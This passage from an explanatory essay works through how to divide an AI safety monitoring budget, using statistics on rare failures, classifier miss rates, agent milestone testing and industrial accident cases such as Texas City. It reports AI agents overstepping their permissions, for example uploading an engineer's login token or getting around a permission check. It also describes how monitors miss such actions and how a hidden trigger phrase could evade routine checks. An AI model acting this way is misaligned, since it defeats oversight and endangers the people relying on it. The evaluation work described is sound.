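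A monitoring team can often do the same. With 50 units a year, the invented company could never cover the alarm's fixed cost of 80 units. But if it can carry money over, it can spend 100 units on the alarm every second year. With $10 million at stake, that averts $3.9 million of losses in those years, or almost $2 million a year on average, compared with $918,000 from spending 50 units on routine checks each year. A team with several models could test a few of them thoroughly, and two companies could share one alarm. Carrying money over won't work for a permanent team that needs its salaries every month. If the 80 units pay for a tool that lasts for years, the alarm is a better buy than the table suggests, since the fixed cost doesn't recur each year.

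The increasing-returns argument is sound when the fixed cost is real and the team cannot save up for it or share it. It is hard to tell whether the argument applies. An outside investigation surely has some start-up cost, but anyone bidding for a large budget would say that a smaller one wouldn't work, whether or not that was true. A team should ask what a smaller version of the alarm detected when someone tried it.

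### Taleb's barbell

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, an essayist and former options trader, is known for an investing strategy he calls a barbell. As Wei describes it in *A barbell option strategy for your craft*, Taleb put most of his money in the safest assets he could find, such as cash or treasury bills, and the rest in options that would pay only if prices moved by an extreme amount. These options usually expired worthless, but they made him tens of millions of dollars in the 1987 crash.

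Geman, Geman and Taleb (2014), in *Tail Risk Constraints and Maximum Entropy*, explain the appeal of the safe end. An investor with 80% of a portfolio in cash cannot lose more than 20% of it, whatever the markets do, and so doesn't need to know the probabilities of extreme events.

The speculative end relies on Jensen's inequality. For any payoff F that curves upward, the average payoff is at least as large as the payoff from the average outcome:

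E[F(X)] ≥ F(E[X]).

*UNDERSTANDING IS A POOR SUBSTITUTE FOR CONVEXITY (ANTIFRAGILITY)* (Taleb, 2012) applies this to trial and error in research. A researcher can keep the results that work and discard the others, so the payoff is the value of the result or zero, whichever is larger. Suppose an experiment has a 10% chance of gaining $10 million and a 90% chance of a result that would lose $2 million if put to use. If the researcher had to use every result, the average outcome would be a loss of $800,000. Because they can discard bad results, the experiment is worth $1 million on average, and it's worth running if it costs less than that. Doubling both the gain and the loss would double the average loss from using every result, but it would also double the value of the experiment to $2 million. This is why Taleb says such bets benefit from uncertainty.

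Some of this applies to monitoring. An alarm has a known cost and may prevent a loss many times larger. It could also well be a bargain, because no seller sets its price, as one does for a financial option.

But the safe end has no equivalent in monitoring. Spending 80% of the budget on routine checks does not cap losses at the other 20%, because the company was exposed to the disaster before it spent anything and remains exposed to whatever the alarm misses. An alarm is closer to insurance against a crash than to a speculative bet, but it is unreliable insurance, because a half-built alarm may detect nothing, whereas half as many options would still pay half as much in a crash.

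A monitoring team is also less able to discard bad results than a cook, who can taste whether a new spice has improved the dish. The team has to spend reviewers' time to find out whether a flag is real, and if it wrongly discards a true alarm, it loses the alarm's whole benefit.

Leaving out medium-sized hazards makes little sense for monitoring either. Suppose the invented company, with its original alarm and diminishing returns, also faces a medium-sized hazard with an expected loss of $3 million a year. Spending 50 units on this hazard would give a 63% chance of catching it. The best split gives it about 15 units, the disaster 82 and routine failures 3. Spending nothing on it would cost the company about $160,000 a year. The barbell also puts most of the money at the safe end, so people who cite it to justify spending most of the budget on disasters are misreading it.

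Concentrating a budget is justified only if the chance of detection curves upward as spending rises. The underlying mistake is to confuse this with Taleb's payoff, which curves upward as the outcome of a trial improves. Jensen's inequality can be applied to spending by comparing a steady 50 units with an even gamble between 0 and 100. With the 80-unit fixed cost, the gamble gives a 20% chance of detection on average and the steady 50 units give none. With the original alarm, the gamble gives 32% and the steady spending 39%. The inequality favours concentration in the first case and moderation in the second, so a team still has to find out how its own chance of detection changes with spending.

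Taleb advises spreading research money over as many small trials as possible, because nobody knows in advance which will succeed. He argues that many small stakes have a higher expected return than one large one. Hendrycks and Woodside likewise believe that most of the value in research comes from a few outliers, and they want the AI safety field to pursue several directions at once. Applied to monitoring, this means funding many cheap probes for different kinds of disaster. But if each probe has a large fixed cost, spreading the budget this way produces alarms that don't work.

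### Concentrating on the riskiest actions

Gooen's June 2026 forum post *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* makes the most direct version of this argument for AI. Gooen estimates that a 100-fold cost on 0.1% of actions adds roughly 10% to the overall cost, and suggests that this could capture much or most of the available safety benefit. The same arithmetic applies to monitoring. He is answering the objection that expensive safety measures can't survive competition, which assumes that a developer must apply them to everything.

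The argument about cost is hard to dispute, but the benefit depends on how much of the risk lies in the chosen 0.1% of actions. Gooen doesn't expect risk to be spread too widely for the plan to work, and the Pareto formula gives a rough idea of how concentrated it must be. The riskiest fraction P of actions carries a share P^(1 − 1/a) of the expected loss, where a is the Pareto exponent. The riskiest 0.1% therefore carry 32% of the expected loss if a = 1.2, but only 3% if a = 2. For them to carry half, a has to be about 1.11 or lower. That isn't absurd, but it is a strong claim about AI risk, and "much or most" depends on it.

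These figures also assume that the developer picks exactly the right actions. One commenter on the post asked what the "top n%" of tasks was a percentage of, and pointed out that developers already run classifiers on every prompt. According to the reply, which gave the example of a production database, existing classifiers mainly refuse openly hazardous requests. The exchange leaves open how to rank the millions of actions in between.

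McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, to detect conversations where a mistake could do significant harm. At a false alarm rate of 1%, their best probe caught 43% of these conversations, and the best of the much larger language models they used as monitors caught 55%. The tests were probably easier than real use in one respect, because the researchers had removed ambiguous cases. But the models were from 2025 or earlier, and newer monitors may do better.

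Error rates like these change Gooen's arithmetic. Suppose 0.1% of actions are critical and a developer gives the 100-fold treatment to every action the best probe flags. About 1.04% of actions will get that treatment, nearly all of them harmless, and the total cost will roughly double instead of rising by 10%. More than half of the critical actions will still get the ordinary treatment.

McKenzie and colleagues found that a cheap filter followed by a more expensive check worked better than either alone at the same cost. Their filters were probes, which cost about a million times less to run than the larger monitors, and only the cases with the most uncertain probe scores went on to a larger monitor. Anthropic uses two stages in Claude Code, its programming agent, to decide which actions to block. According to company figures reported by the blog gu-log (2026), the first stage wrongly flagged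 8.5% of 10,000 real actions, and the full system only 0.4%. But the full system missed 17% of 52 real cases where the agent had overstepped its instructions, while the first stage missed 6.6%. With only 52 cases, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 30%.

If a developer could pick out critical actions with a 0.4% false alarm rate and a 17% miss rate, Gooen's plan would raise total costs by about 48%. That is much better than doubling them, but still almost five times his estimate of 10%. Keeping the increase near 10% would require a false alarm rate well below 0.1%.

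Gooen's other suggestion avoids much of this problem. A developer can arrange the work so that only a few agents can take critical actions, instead of guessing which actions are critical. Companies do the same when they give only a few trusted employees access to the bank account. If only three agents have the password to a production database, the team knows which agents to watch. But this works only if other agents can't get around the restrictions. Anthropic's internal log of agents overstepping their instructions includes an incident in which an agent uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster.

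## What can routine checks reveal about rare disasters?

The invented company will probably go ten years without the disaster occurring, while its routine checks return many thousands of clean results. If a long clean record showed that a disaster was unlikely, the company could spend less on the alarm. The strength of that evidence depends on the length of the record and on what the team tested.

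### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of requests, and a team tests n requests drawn at random from those that real users send. The chance that every test comes back clean is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

A high failure rate makes a clean record unlikely, so the team can rule out any rate that would have given its record less than a 5% chance. The highest rate it can't rule out solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

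p ≈ 3/n.

If an event has not occurred in n independent trials, its rate is, with 95% confidence, no more than about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who had done more than 30 operations without seeing a particular complication. A surgeon with 100 operations and no deaths can rule out, with 95% confidence, only death rates above about 3%.

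A team therefore needs about 3 million tests without a failure to show that a model fails less than once in a million requests. The table shows how much less a team can learn from 1,000 tests.

| True failure rate | Chance that 1,000 tests all come back clean | Clean tests needed to rule this rate out | Failures in a billion requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Less than 0.01% | 300 | 10 million |
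| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 3,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 30,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 3 million | 1,000 |

The cost of 3 million tests depends on what the team is testing. Short questions at a tenth of a cent each would cost $3,000, while short agent tasks at a dollar each would cost $3 million. The team may have to pay again whenever the developer updates the model, because the old results came from a different system. If one test reveals a failure, the team needs about 4.7 million tests in total to support the same claim. Some methods need far fewer tests because they target likely failures, but they require further assumptions.

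The 95% confidence level means that if the failure rate is really above 3/n, the team had less than a 5% chance of getting a clean record. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below 3/n. A team that checks hundreds of hazards this way could wrongly clear a few of them.

The derivation assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. A thousand prompts written by the same two people may all miss the same weakness. An attacker who wants help with a weapon also doesn't pick requests at random, so finding no failures in a sample of ordinary traffic is weak evidence of what that person could get the model to do.

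*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the upper bound as an estimate, even out of caution, can backfire. Suppose a team that sets its budget this way has tested a model 1,000 times for one dangerous behaviour and 100,000 times for another, and seen no failures. The upper bounds on the failure rates are 0.3% and 0.003%. If both behaviours would do equal harm, the team would treat the first as 100 times as serious, only because it had run fewer tests.

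The paper recommends starting from a probability distribution that reflects everything the team knows, called an informative prior, and updating it with the test results. A team that starts from a supposedly neutral distribution instead still has to choose among several, which can lead to conflicting conclusions. After 1,000 clean tests, a uniform prior gives an average failure rate of about 1 in 1,000, while another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives about 1 in 2,000. The choice of prior alone would change the team's estimate of expected loss by a factor of two.

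### Testing an agent one step at a time

Many disasters that worry evaluators would require an AI agent to complete several steps, such as setting up its own servers and then acquiring money to run them. An agent that is bad at each step will almost never complete the whole task in testing. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind divided such tasks into milestones and ran the agent ten times from a prepared starting point for each milestone. On one task with four milestones, two early Gemini models failed all forty runs.

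Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, work out what a record like this proves about an agent that can keep trying. They require 97.5% confidence, so they rule out any set of success rates that would have given the clean record less than a 1-in-40 chance. If the success rate p is the same at every milestone, the highest rate they can't rule out solves (1 − p)⁴⁰ = 1/40, which gives p = 8.8%. The chance of passing all four milestones in a row is then at most 0.088⁴, or about 1 in 16,600. (Unequal rates that fit the record give a lower chance.)

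If none of forty runs completed the whole task, that would show only that the chance of completing it in one run was below 8.8%. Testing the milestones separately makes that bound about 1,500 times lower, because the evaluator can multiply four small probabilities.

In deployment, an agent may get many attempts. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues count each try at a single milestone as one attempt, and ask how many attempts the agent can have before its chance of finishing might exceed 1%. The answer depends on what happens after a failure:

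- **Every failure sends the agent back to the start.** The agent needs four successes in a row. In B attempts there are B − 3 places where such a run could fall, so the chance of finishing is at most (B − 3) × 0.088⁴. This stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. A computer-assisted proof extends the limit to 185, mainly because failed tries use up some of the places where a run could begin.
- **The agent keeps its progress.** Four successes anywhere will do. In 10 attempts there are 210 ways to choose which four succeed, compared with seven places for an unbroken run. The chance of finishing is about 0.8% after 10 attempts and 1.2% after 11, so the record certifies only 10.

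If an agent kept its progress and had an 8.8% success rate at each milestone, it would finish within 169 attempts more than 99.9% of the time. The forty clean runs could have come from that agent or from one that almost never finishes.

More attempts raise the risk much faster if the agent keeps its progress after a failure than if it has to start over. While the risk is small, doubling the attempts multiplies it by about 16 for an agent that keeps its progress through four milestones, but only roughly doubles it for one that starts over. To certify a risk of at most 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts, an evaluator needs about 16 million clean runs if the agent keeps its progress and about 1,200 if it starts over.

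Many real tasks probably resemble the second case at least in part. For example, an agent that has rented a server still has it after failing at the next step. An evaluator who wants to rely on a clean record should therefore find out what progress a failure would erase, which may be much cheaper than running more tests.

The paper also covers agents that save their progress only at certain checkpoints, and advises how to divide a test budget for them. Suppose an agent passes each of four milestones 1% of the time and saves its progress after the third. It needs about a million attempts to pass the first three in a row, but only about 100 more to pass the fourth. With 10,000 attempts available, the first three milestones are a real obstacle and the fourth is hardly one. The paper proves that, for very rare risks and many attempts, the best plan divides the tests equally among the milestones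 that are still obstacles and uses almost none on the others.

All of this depends on an assumption that the tests don't check. The agent's success rate from a prepared position must be at least as high as its success rate at the same milestone in deployment, whatever happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption. It can fail if the agent learns from earlier attempts or reaches a better position in deployment than the one the evaluators prepared. The model also requires that the agent can't skip a milestone or find another route. Højmark and colleagues (2024), cited in the paper, reported that milestone-based estimates can be lower than the rate at which agents complete the whole task.

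The assumption also fails if one hidden factor determines whether several steps succeed. Suppose the agent succeeds at everything when instructions are written in a certain style, fails at everything otherwise, and 8.8% of users write in that style. Each of the four milestones, tested separately with a new user, has an 8.8% success rate, and multiplying the four rates gives 1 in 16,600. But the agent completes the whole task for 8.8% of users. The evaluator could not tell from the forty clean runs which multiplication was wrong.

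### When the budget leaves out the hardest tasks

A clean record can also come from tests that are too easy. In Bova's simulations, described earlier, an evaluator short of money drops the hardest tasks first, and then discovers a dangerous capability late or never if they rely on a weighted test score. A small example shows the arithmetic behind this.

In the simulation, an AI system reaches the danger threshold when it succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person 2²⁰ seconds, or about 12 days. (The published paper prints this as "220 seconds".) Difficulty is the number of times one second must double to reach the length of the task, so a 12-day task has difficulty 20. The weighted score multiplies the success rate at each difficulty by the difficulty and adds up the results. The table uses success rates we invented for a system exactly at the threshold.

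| Difficulty | Time a person needs | Relative cost | Success rate | Contribution to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 3 days | 1 | 90% | 16.2 |
| 19 | 6 days | 2 | 75% | 14.3 |
| 20 | 12 days | 4 | 50% | 10.0 |
| 21 | 24 days | 8 | 25% | 5.3 |
| 22 | 49 days | 16 | 10% | 2.2 |

The full test costs 31 units and gives a score of 47.9, so the evaluator sounds the alarm at that score. An evaluator with only 7 units has to drop the two hardest levels. The same system then scores about 40 and has to improve further before it reaches 47.9 on the easier test. If the length of task AI systems can do doubles every seven months, as Bova assumes from METR data published in 2025, the alarm comes five or six months late. With only 3 units, the evaluator can run just the two easiest levels, and the alarm never sounds because even a perfect system scores only 37.

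The logistic estimator, a curve-fitting method that did well on small budgets in the same simulations, avoids this by using the pattern in the results. The odds of success are 9 to 1 at three days and 3 to 1 at six days. If each doubling of the task's length divides the odds by three, they should be even at 12 days, which is the threshold. The evaluator can work this out without running any 12-day tasks.

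The simulations favour the logistic method, however, because Bova generated the results from a logistic curve, which is the shape the method fits. He also gave the curve a fixed slope, although the slopes in the real data varied a good deal. A real system might do well on six-day tasks and fail on longer ones for a reason that shorter tasks never expose, or its ability on long tasks might jump suddenly.

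The extrapolation is also sensitive to error. If the three-day success rate in our example came out at 80% instead of 90%, the same calculation would put the halfway point at about 86 days instead of 12. An evaluator who relies on cheap tasks should run many of them, plus an occasional hard task to check that the curve still holds.

### Heinrich's triangle

Routine checks also find many small failures, and according to a popular theory, these predict large ones. Herbert Heinrich, an early writer on industrial safety, proposed in 1931 that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. According to the Open University's *Assessing risk in engineering, work and life*, he based this on work with about 1,500 organisations. Safety managers usually draw the ratio as a triangle with the major injury at the top, and many have concluded that reducing the small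 accidents at the bottom will also reduce deaths.

The ratio of minor accidents to disasters doesn't show that preventing minor accidents will prevent disasters. Suppose a factory has 300 slips on wet floors for every explosion. If it puts down mats and halves the slips, it will have 150 slips for every explosion and just as many explosions as before. We could expect fewer explosions only if slips and explosions had causes in common.

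Critics have also attacked Heinrich's evidence. In Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, a safety consultant named Erickson objects that Heinrich's work wasn't scientific because he relied on accident reports that supervisors had filled in. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, note that his original data are no longer available, so nobody can check the ratio. The later studies they review disagree. A study of medication errors found no fixed ratio, while several others found one. Research on British railways found similar causes behind accidents and near misses, but another study found that severe and minor accidents had different causes. Manuele, one of Heinrich's best-known critics, argued that many deaths happen with no warning from smaller incidents.

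Yorio and Moore tested the theory on 27,446 US mines from 2000 to 2012. For each mine, they used the number of incidents in one year to predict whether anyone would die there in the next. They reported the results as odds ratios, where a ratio of 1.10 means that each additional incident multiplies the odds of at least one death the next year by 1.10.

| Incident in the previous year | Number recorded | Odds ratio on its own | Odds ratio after adjusting for hours worked and other incidents |
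|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 1,613 | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 99,643 | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Other reportable injury | 47,643 | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Reportable event with no injury | 22,140 | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Each kind of incident predicts deaths when considered alone. Most of the effect disappears after the adjustment, largely because big mines have more hours of work and therefore more accidents of every kind. The two most common kinds of injury then no longer predict deaths. The ratios also change with the definition of severity, and Yorio and Moore conclude that a fixed ratio isn't realistic.

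Events that hurt nobody still have a small effect after the adjustment, even though ordinary injuries do not. The mine safety regulator requires reports of specific dangers such as gas ignitions, fires and roof falls, whether or not anyone is hurt. About 75% of the no-injury events were falls of rock from the roof or the working face, and any of these could have killed a person standing underneath. Yorio and Moore suggest that these events shared causes with the deaths, though they call the idea speculative.

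They also say that reducing small incidents should reduce deaths by an unknown amount. Their data support this claim less well than they support the prediction. A badly run mine may have more roof falls and more deaths, but that doesn't show that preventing one roof fall makes the rest of the mine safer. To do that, the mine would have to fix whatever makes its roofs unstable.

### The Texas City refinery

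On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City restarted a processing unit after maintenance. For over three hours they pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower without draining any. At one point the tower held 158 feet of liquid, while the instrument that measured it showed about 8 feet. Liquid spilled out through a vent stack and formed a cloud of vapour, which exploded. The accident killed 15 people, injured 180 and cost more than $1.5 billion.

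BP mostly measured the wrong kind of safety. The CSB, the US federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, found in its 2007 final report that the refinery's very low rate of personal injuries misled the company about the danger of fires and explosions. BP's formula also counted a death the same as any other injury. Even after three people died at the site in 2004, BP managers increased the site's performance bonuses.

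The Baker Panel (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007) examined all five of BP's US refineries. It distinguished personal safety, which concerns accidents such as falls and vehicle crashes, from process safety, which concerns leaks, fires and explosions. BP had improved its personal safety considerably, and the panel concluded that the company mistook this for evidence of good process safety and gained "a false sense of confidence".

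The regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, made a similar mistake by concentrating its inspections on workplaces with high injury rates. A CSB investigator quoted in Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP* said that the agency had carried out only one planned process-safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998, despite a series of fatal accidents there.

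Better evidence was available. The same vent stack had released flammable material in eight earlier incidents, and BP investigated only two of them as safety incidents. In more than three-quarters of the unit's startups over the previous five years, the liquid in the tower had risen above the range of the measuring instrument, and in nearly half it stayed there for over an hour. The refinery's computers had stored the readings, but according to the CSB, operators didn't report them and managers didn't look them up. Routinely checking those records after each startup would have cost far less than an outside investigation, and would have shown that workers regularly overfilled the tower.

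A routine check would not have shown which startup would end in an explosion. Most earlier startups did no serious harm, which is probably why the staff came to accept the overfilling as normal. But the overfilling gave the company a reason to repair the instruments and enforce the startup procedure without having to predict when an accident would happen.

The absence of an explosion was much weaker evidence. The Baker Panel warned that time without an accident doesn't necessarily mean that all is well. A plant with a 1-in-100 chance of disaster each year has a 90% chance of getting through ten years safely, and a plant with a 1-in-1,000 chance has a 99% chance. Ten years without a disaster therefore do very little to distinguish the two plants, even though one is ten times as dangerous.

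Monitoring prevents a loss only if someone acts on the result. Managers at the Texas City refinery had already received several warnings before the explosion, so more information alone would not have been enough to prevent it. A safety plan dated eight days before the explosion included a warning that the site would likely "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". The CSB also describes years of budget cuts and slow repairs.

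### When small failures share a cause with disasters

Routine checks can reveal the risk of a rare disaster when the failures they find share a cause with it. At Texas City, high liquid levels shared a cause with the explosion, while twisted ankles did not. In the mines, a roof fall that missed everyone probably had the same cause as one that killed someone.

A shared cause can greatly reduce the number of tests a team needs. Let r be the rate of a small failure that can lead to the disaster, c the chance that it does so, and o the rate of disasters that happen in some other way. The total rate of disasters is

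r × c + o.

Suppose an AI agent can leak a company's passwords only after it ignores a limit on its permissions, and at most 1 in 1,000 such violations ends in a leak. To show that leaks happen less than once in a million tasks, the team only needs to show that violations happen less than once in a thousand. By the rule of three, that takes about 3,000 tests with no violations, instead of 3 million with no leaks.

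Each part of this argument can fail. The team has to know c, but may only be able to guess it. The agent may be more likely to violate its permissions when passwords are available, which would make c higher in the cases that matter. A leak may also happen by another route that involves no violations, and 3,000 clean tests provide no evidence about o.

A shared cause also changes the best division of the budget. Suppose routine checks at the invented company can catch some share of the disaster risk as easily as they catch routine failures, while the alarm still covers all the disaster risk and works independently. With the original detection curves and a budget of 100 units, the best split varies with that share as follows.

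| Share of disaster risk that routine checks can catch | Best spending on routine checks | Total loss averted a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 units | $6.35 million |
| 10% | 12 units | $6.49 million |
| 25% | 21 units | $6.85 million |
| 50% | 36 units | $7.76 million |
| 90% | 75 units | $10.03 million |

If routine checks can catch even a tenth of the disaster risk, the company should more than double its spending on them. But if it spends 36 units on routine checks because it believes they cover half of the disaster risk, and they cover none, it averts about $770,000 less a year than it could have. BP made this kind of mistake when it relied on injury rates.

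A team can find out whether a small failure shares a cause with a possible disaster by asking what stopped the failure from becoming one. If an agent got around a permission check to delete a temporary file, and only luck kept it from deleting a customer database, the team should count the deletion as a near miss because the same cause could have led to either. If a model gave the wrong date in a summary, it is hard to describe how different circumstances would have made that error catastrophic. The team can also work backwards from a real accident, such as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, and search the logs for earlier events involving the same weakness.

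The value of a near miss depends on what the team does next. Restoring the deleted file repairs the small harm but leaves the faulty permission check in place for the next agent, whereas fixing the check removes one route to the disaster. A team that records only how many incidents it has closed can't tell whether the underlying faults were fixed.

Some disasters have no milder versions that routine checks could catch. A model might behave well on every ordinary request and give dangerous help only when a user enters one unusual phrase. Routine checks on ordinary traffic would almost certainly miss that failure, however many the team ran, so the team would have to search for it directly.

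## How can tests be aimed at rare failures?

A team can concentrate on the requests most likely to go wrong, or use a method that gets more information from each test, instead of running millions of random tests.

### Testing in two stages

A language model can give a different answer each time it receives the same prompt, so one good answer doesn't show that the next will be good. If a prompt produces a harmful answer 1% of the time, a team that runs it five times has a 5% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer. Running it 150 times raises that chance to 78%.

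In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) measured how many such prompts a short test misses. They ran 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark, five times each on two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B. In a separate round, they ran every prompt 150 times. Another language model judged whether each answer was a failure.

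| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that failed, 5 runs per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Share of answers that failed, 150 runs per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts that failed at least once in 5 runs | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts that failed at least once in 150 runs | 1,554 | 290 |
| Prompts that failed only in the 150 runs ("hidden failures") | 790 | 214 |

Five runs per prompt were enough to estimate the overall failure rate, because they added up to more than 28,000 answers. But they missed about half of the prompts that made Qwen fail in the longer test and about three-quarters of those that made Gemma fail.

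A team can rarely run every prompt 150 times, so Broadwater and Broadwater looked for a way to choose which prompts to run more. They trained a statistical model on the results of the five runs to predict, from a prompt's wording and meaning, how likely it is to fail. To keep the test fair, they scored each prompt with a version of the model that had not been trained on any prompts of the same kind. Then they ranked the prompts that had passed all five runs.

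For Qwen, 201 of the 493 prompts in the top tenth (41%) were hidden failures, compared with 16% of all the prompts that had passed. Running the 150 tests on only this tenth would have found 25.4% of the hidden failures, compared with about 10% for a random tenth. For Gemma, the top tenth contained 18.7% of its hidden failures.

A much simpler ranking did almost as well. Sorting the prompts by how similar in meaning they were to known failures found 24% of the hidden failures for Qwen and 17% for Gemma. Sorting them by length, longest first, did worse than chance for Qwen.

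The judge's labels are a weak point. One of the researchers graded 200 answers without seeing those labels and agreed with the judge on 80% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.598, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Labelling errors matter more as the number of runs grows, because a single wrong label is enough to make a safe prompt count as a hidden failure. If the judge wrongly flagged 1 safe answer in 4,000 at random, that would produce about 200 hidden failures for Gemma, nearly as many as the study found. Random errors could not explain why the rankings beat chance, but a judge might make the same mistake on many similar prompts. A team should have people read the flagged answers before it acts on the count.

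Three-quarters of Qwen's hidden failures were outside the top-scoring tenth of prompts, so a low score doesn't show that a prompt is safe. Broadwater and Broadwater also warn that the ranking may not hold for real traffic or for a system that has changed since the test.

For rare disasters, the bigger problem is that the ranking has to learn from failures in the first stage, so if that stage produces none, the team has nothing to rank by. The ranking worked less well for Gemma, with 84 failing prompts to learn from, than for Qwen, with 771. In a smaller experiment on 313 prompts from another benchmark, StrongREJECT, one setting had only two hidden failures. The ranking found one of them, but two failures are too few to judge it by.

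### Neyman's rule

Concentrating tests on risky prompts distorts the measured failure rate. The 41% above is the rate for the riskiest tenth of a benchmark, not the rate users would experience. To estimate the overall rate, a team can divide requests into groups, estimate the failure rate in each, and weight each estimate by the group's share of real traffic.

Suppose group h makes up a share W_h of traffic and has a failure rate p_h, and the team runs n_h tests on it. The variance of the overall estimate, which measures its random error, is the sum over all groups of

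W_h² p_h(1 − p_h)/n_h.

For a fixed total number of tests, this sum is smallest when

n_h is proportional to W_h √(p_h(1 − p_h)).

This is Neyman's rule, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman. When failures are rare, 1 − p_h is close to 1, so the number of tests per unit of traffic should rise with the square root of the failure rate. The square root appears for the same reason as in the schedule of regular checks. If the cost per test differs between groups, the team should also divide each n_h by the square root of that cost.

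For example, suppose 1% of requests concern dangerous chemicals, and the model fails on 1 in 100 of these and 1 in a million of all others. The overall failure rate is about 1 in 10,000. A team that runs 10,000 tests on randomly chosen requests expects to see about one failure, and the typical error in its estimate is as large as the rate. If the team follows Neyman's rule, it runs about half the tests on requests about dangerous chemicals, and the typical error falls to about 20% of the rate. Random testing would take roughly 250,000 tests to reach the same precision.

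The rule requires failure rates that the team hasn't measured yet. The team can estimate them from a small first round of tests, but if a group has no failures in that round, the formula gives it no tests in the next, and the team may never discover that the estimate was wrong. It is safer to assume a plausible upper value for such a group's failure rate than zero.

Neyman's rule also doesn't guarantee enough tests to measure the failure rate in every group. In the example, 5,000 tests on ordinary requests would almost certainly find no failures. This has little effect on the estimate of the overall failure rate, because ordinary requests produce only 1% of all failures. But it could badly distort an estimate of expected loss if each of those failures were a thousand times as harmful as the others. A team estimating expected loss should therefore multiply each group's weight by the harm of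 a failure in that group.

A team that wants to find failures rather than measure their rate should divide its tests differently. Running all 10,000 tests on requests about chemicals would turn up about 100 failures to fix, while dividing them by Neyman's rule would turn up about 50. Existing work is mostly about measurement. Broadwater and Broadwater note that researchers have already applied an approximate form of Neyman's rule to language models to estimate average performance efficiently.

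### Forecasting from the worst test results

As described earlier, Jones and colleagues forecast the risk in a large deployment from the queries most likely to fail in a small test.

In most of their experiments, a query's failure probability p was the probability that the model would give one particular harmful sentence, which is far cheaper to calculate than sampling thousands of answers. They then convert each probability into a score,

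ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which is higher for queries that are more likely to fail. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests a simple pattern for the highest scores. If they behave like those of a Gumbel distribution, one of the theory's standard curves, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ falls along a straight line:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b,

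where S(ψ) is that share and a is negative. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. The score that only one query in n exceeds has S = 1/n, so solving for it gives

Q(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.

(The published formula has the wrong sign in front of b.) The worst query's score rises by the same amount each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a failure probability of about 10⁻⁶, and the worst of 1,000 has about 10⁻⁵. The exponent has shrunk by a sixth, from 6 to 5. Under the Gumbel pattern, it shrinks by another sixth each time the number of queries grows tenfold, to 4.17 for 10,000 queries and 3.47 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries should therefore fail about once in 3,000 attempts. A persistent user could get a harmful answer from that query within a few thousand tries, even though the worst query in the 1,000-query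 test failed only about once in 100,000 attempts.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic models from 2024, using queries about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. When they used a test of 900 queries to forecast the probability for the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, the share was 72%. A tenfold error can still change a budget substantially. If the invented company believed the disaster's expected loss was $10 million a year when it was $1 million, it would spend 95 units on the alarm instead of the best amount, 57.

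The direction of the error also matters, because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. The Gumbel method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten.

Most importantly, the forecasts assume that test queries come from the same distribution as deployment queries. Attackers break this assumption whenever they invent a new approach, and ordinary users may break it when they find new uses for a model. The forecasts also depend on only ten data points, so a different random test set can give a noticeably different answer. They were tested over a thousandfold increase in queries, but going from a test of 1,000 to a service that handles a billion would be a millionfold increase, and nobody knows whether the line stays straight that far.

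Counting only one exact sentence is another weakness, because a model can reveal the same information in other words. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment that sampled complete answers and checked them for a key term. In this experiment, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst query would fail more than half the time.

One experiment tested whether forecasts can help divide a testing budget. A tester can have a cheap AI model write many attack queries or an expensive one write fewer, better ones. Forecasts from a small trial of each picked the better option in 63% of 223 cases, while always choosing the option that won more often would have been right in 54%. In cases where the choice mattered more because the better option led to a failure probability over a hundred times higher, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

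### Sampling from a model that fails more often

Estimating the probability of any harmful answer, rather than one particular sentence, normally takes a great many samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to the open model Llama-3.1-8B. The model gave harmful help on 1.6% of the requests when they took one answer to each, and at least once on 74% when they took 10,000 answers to each.

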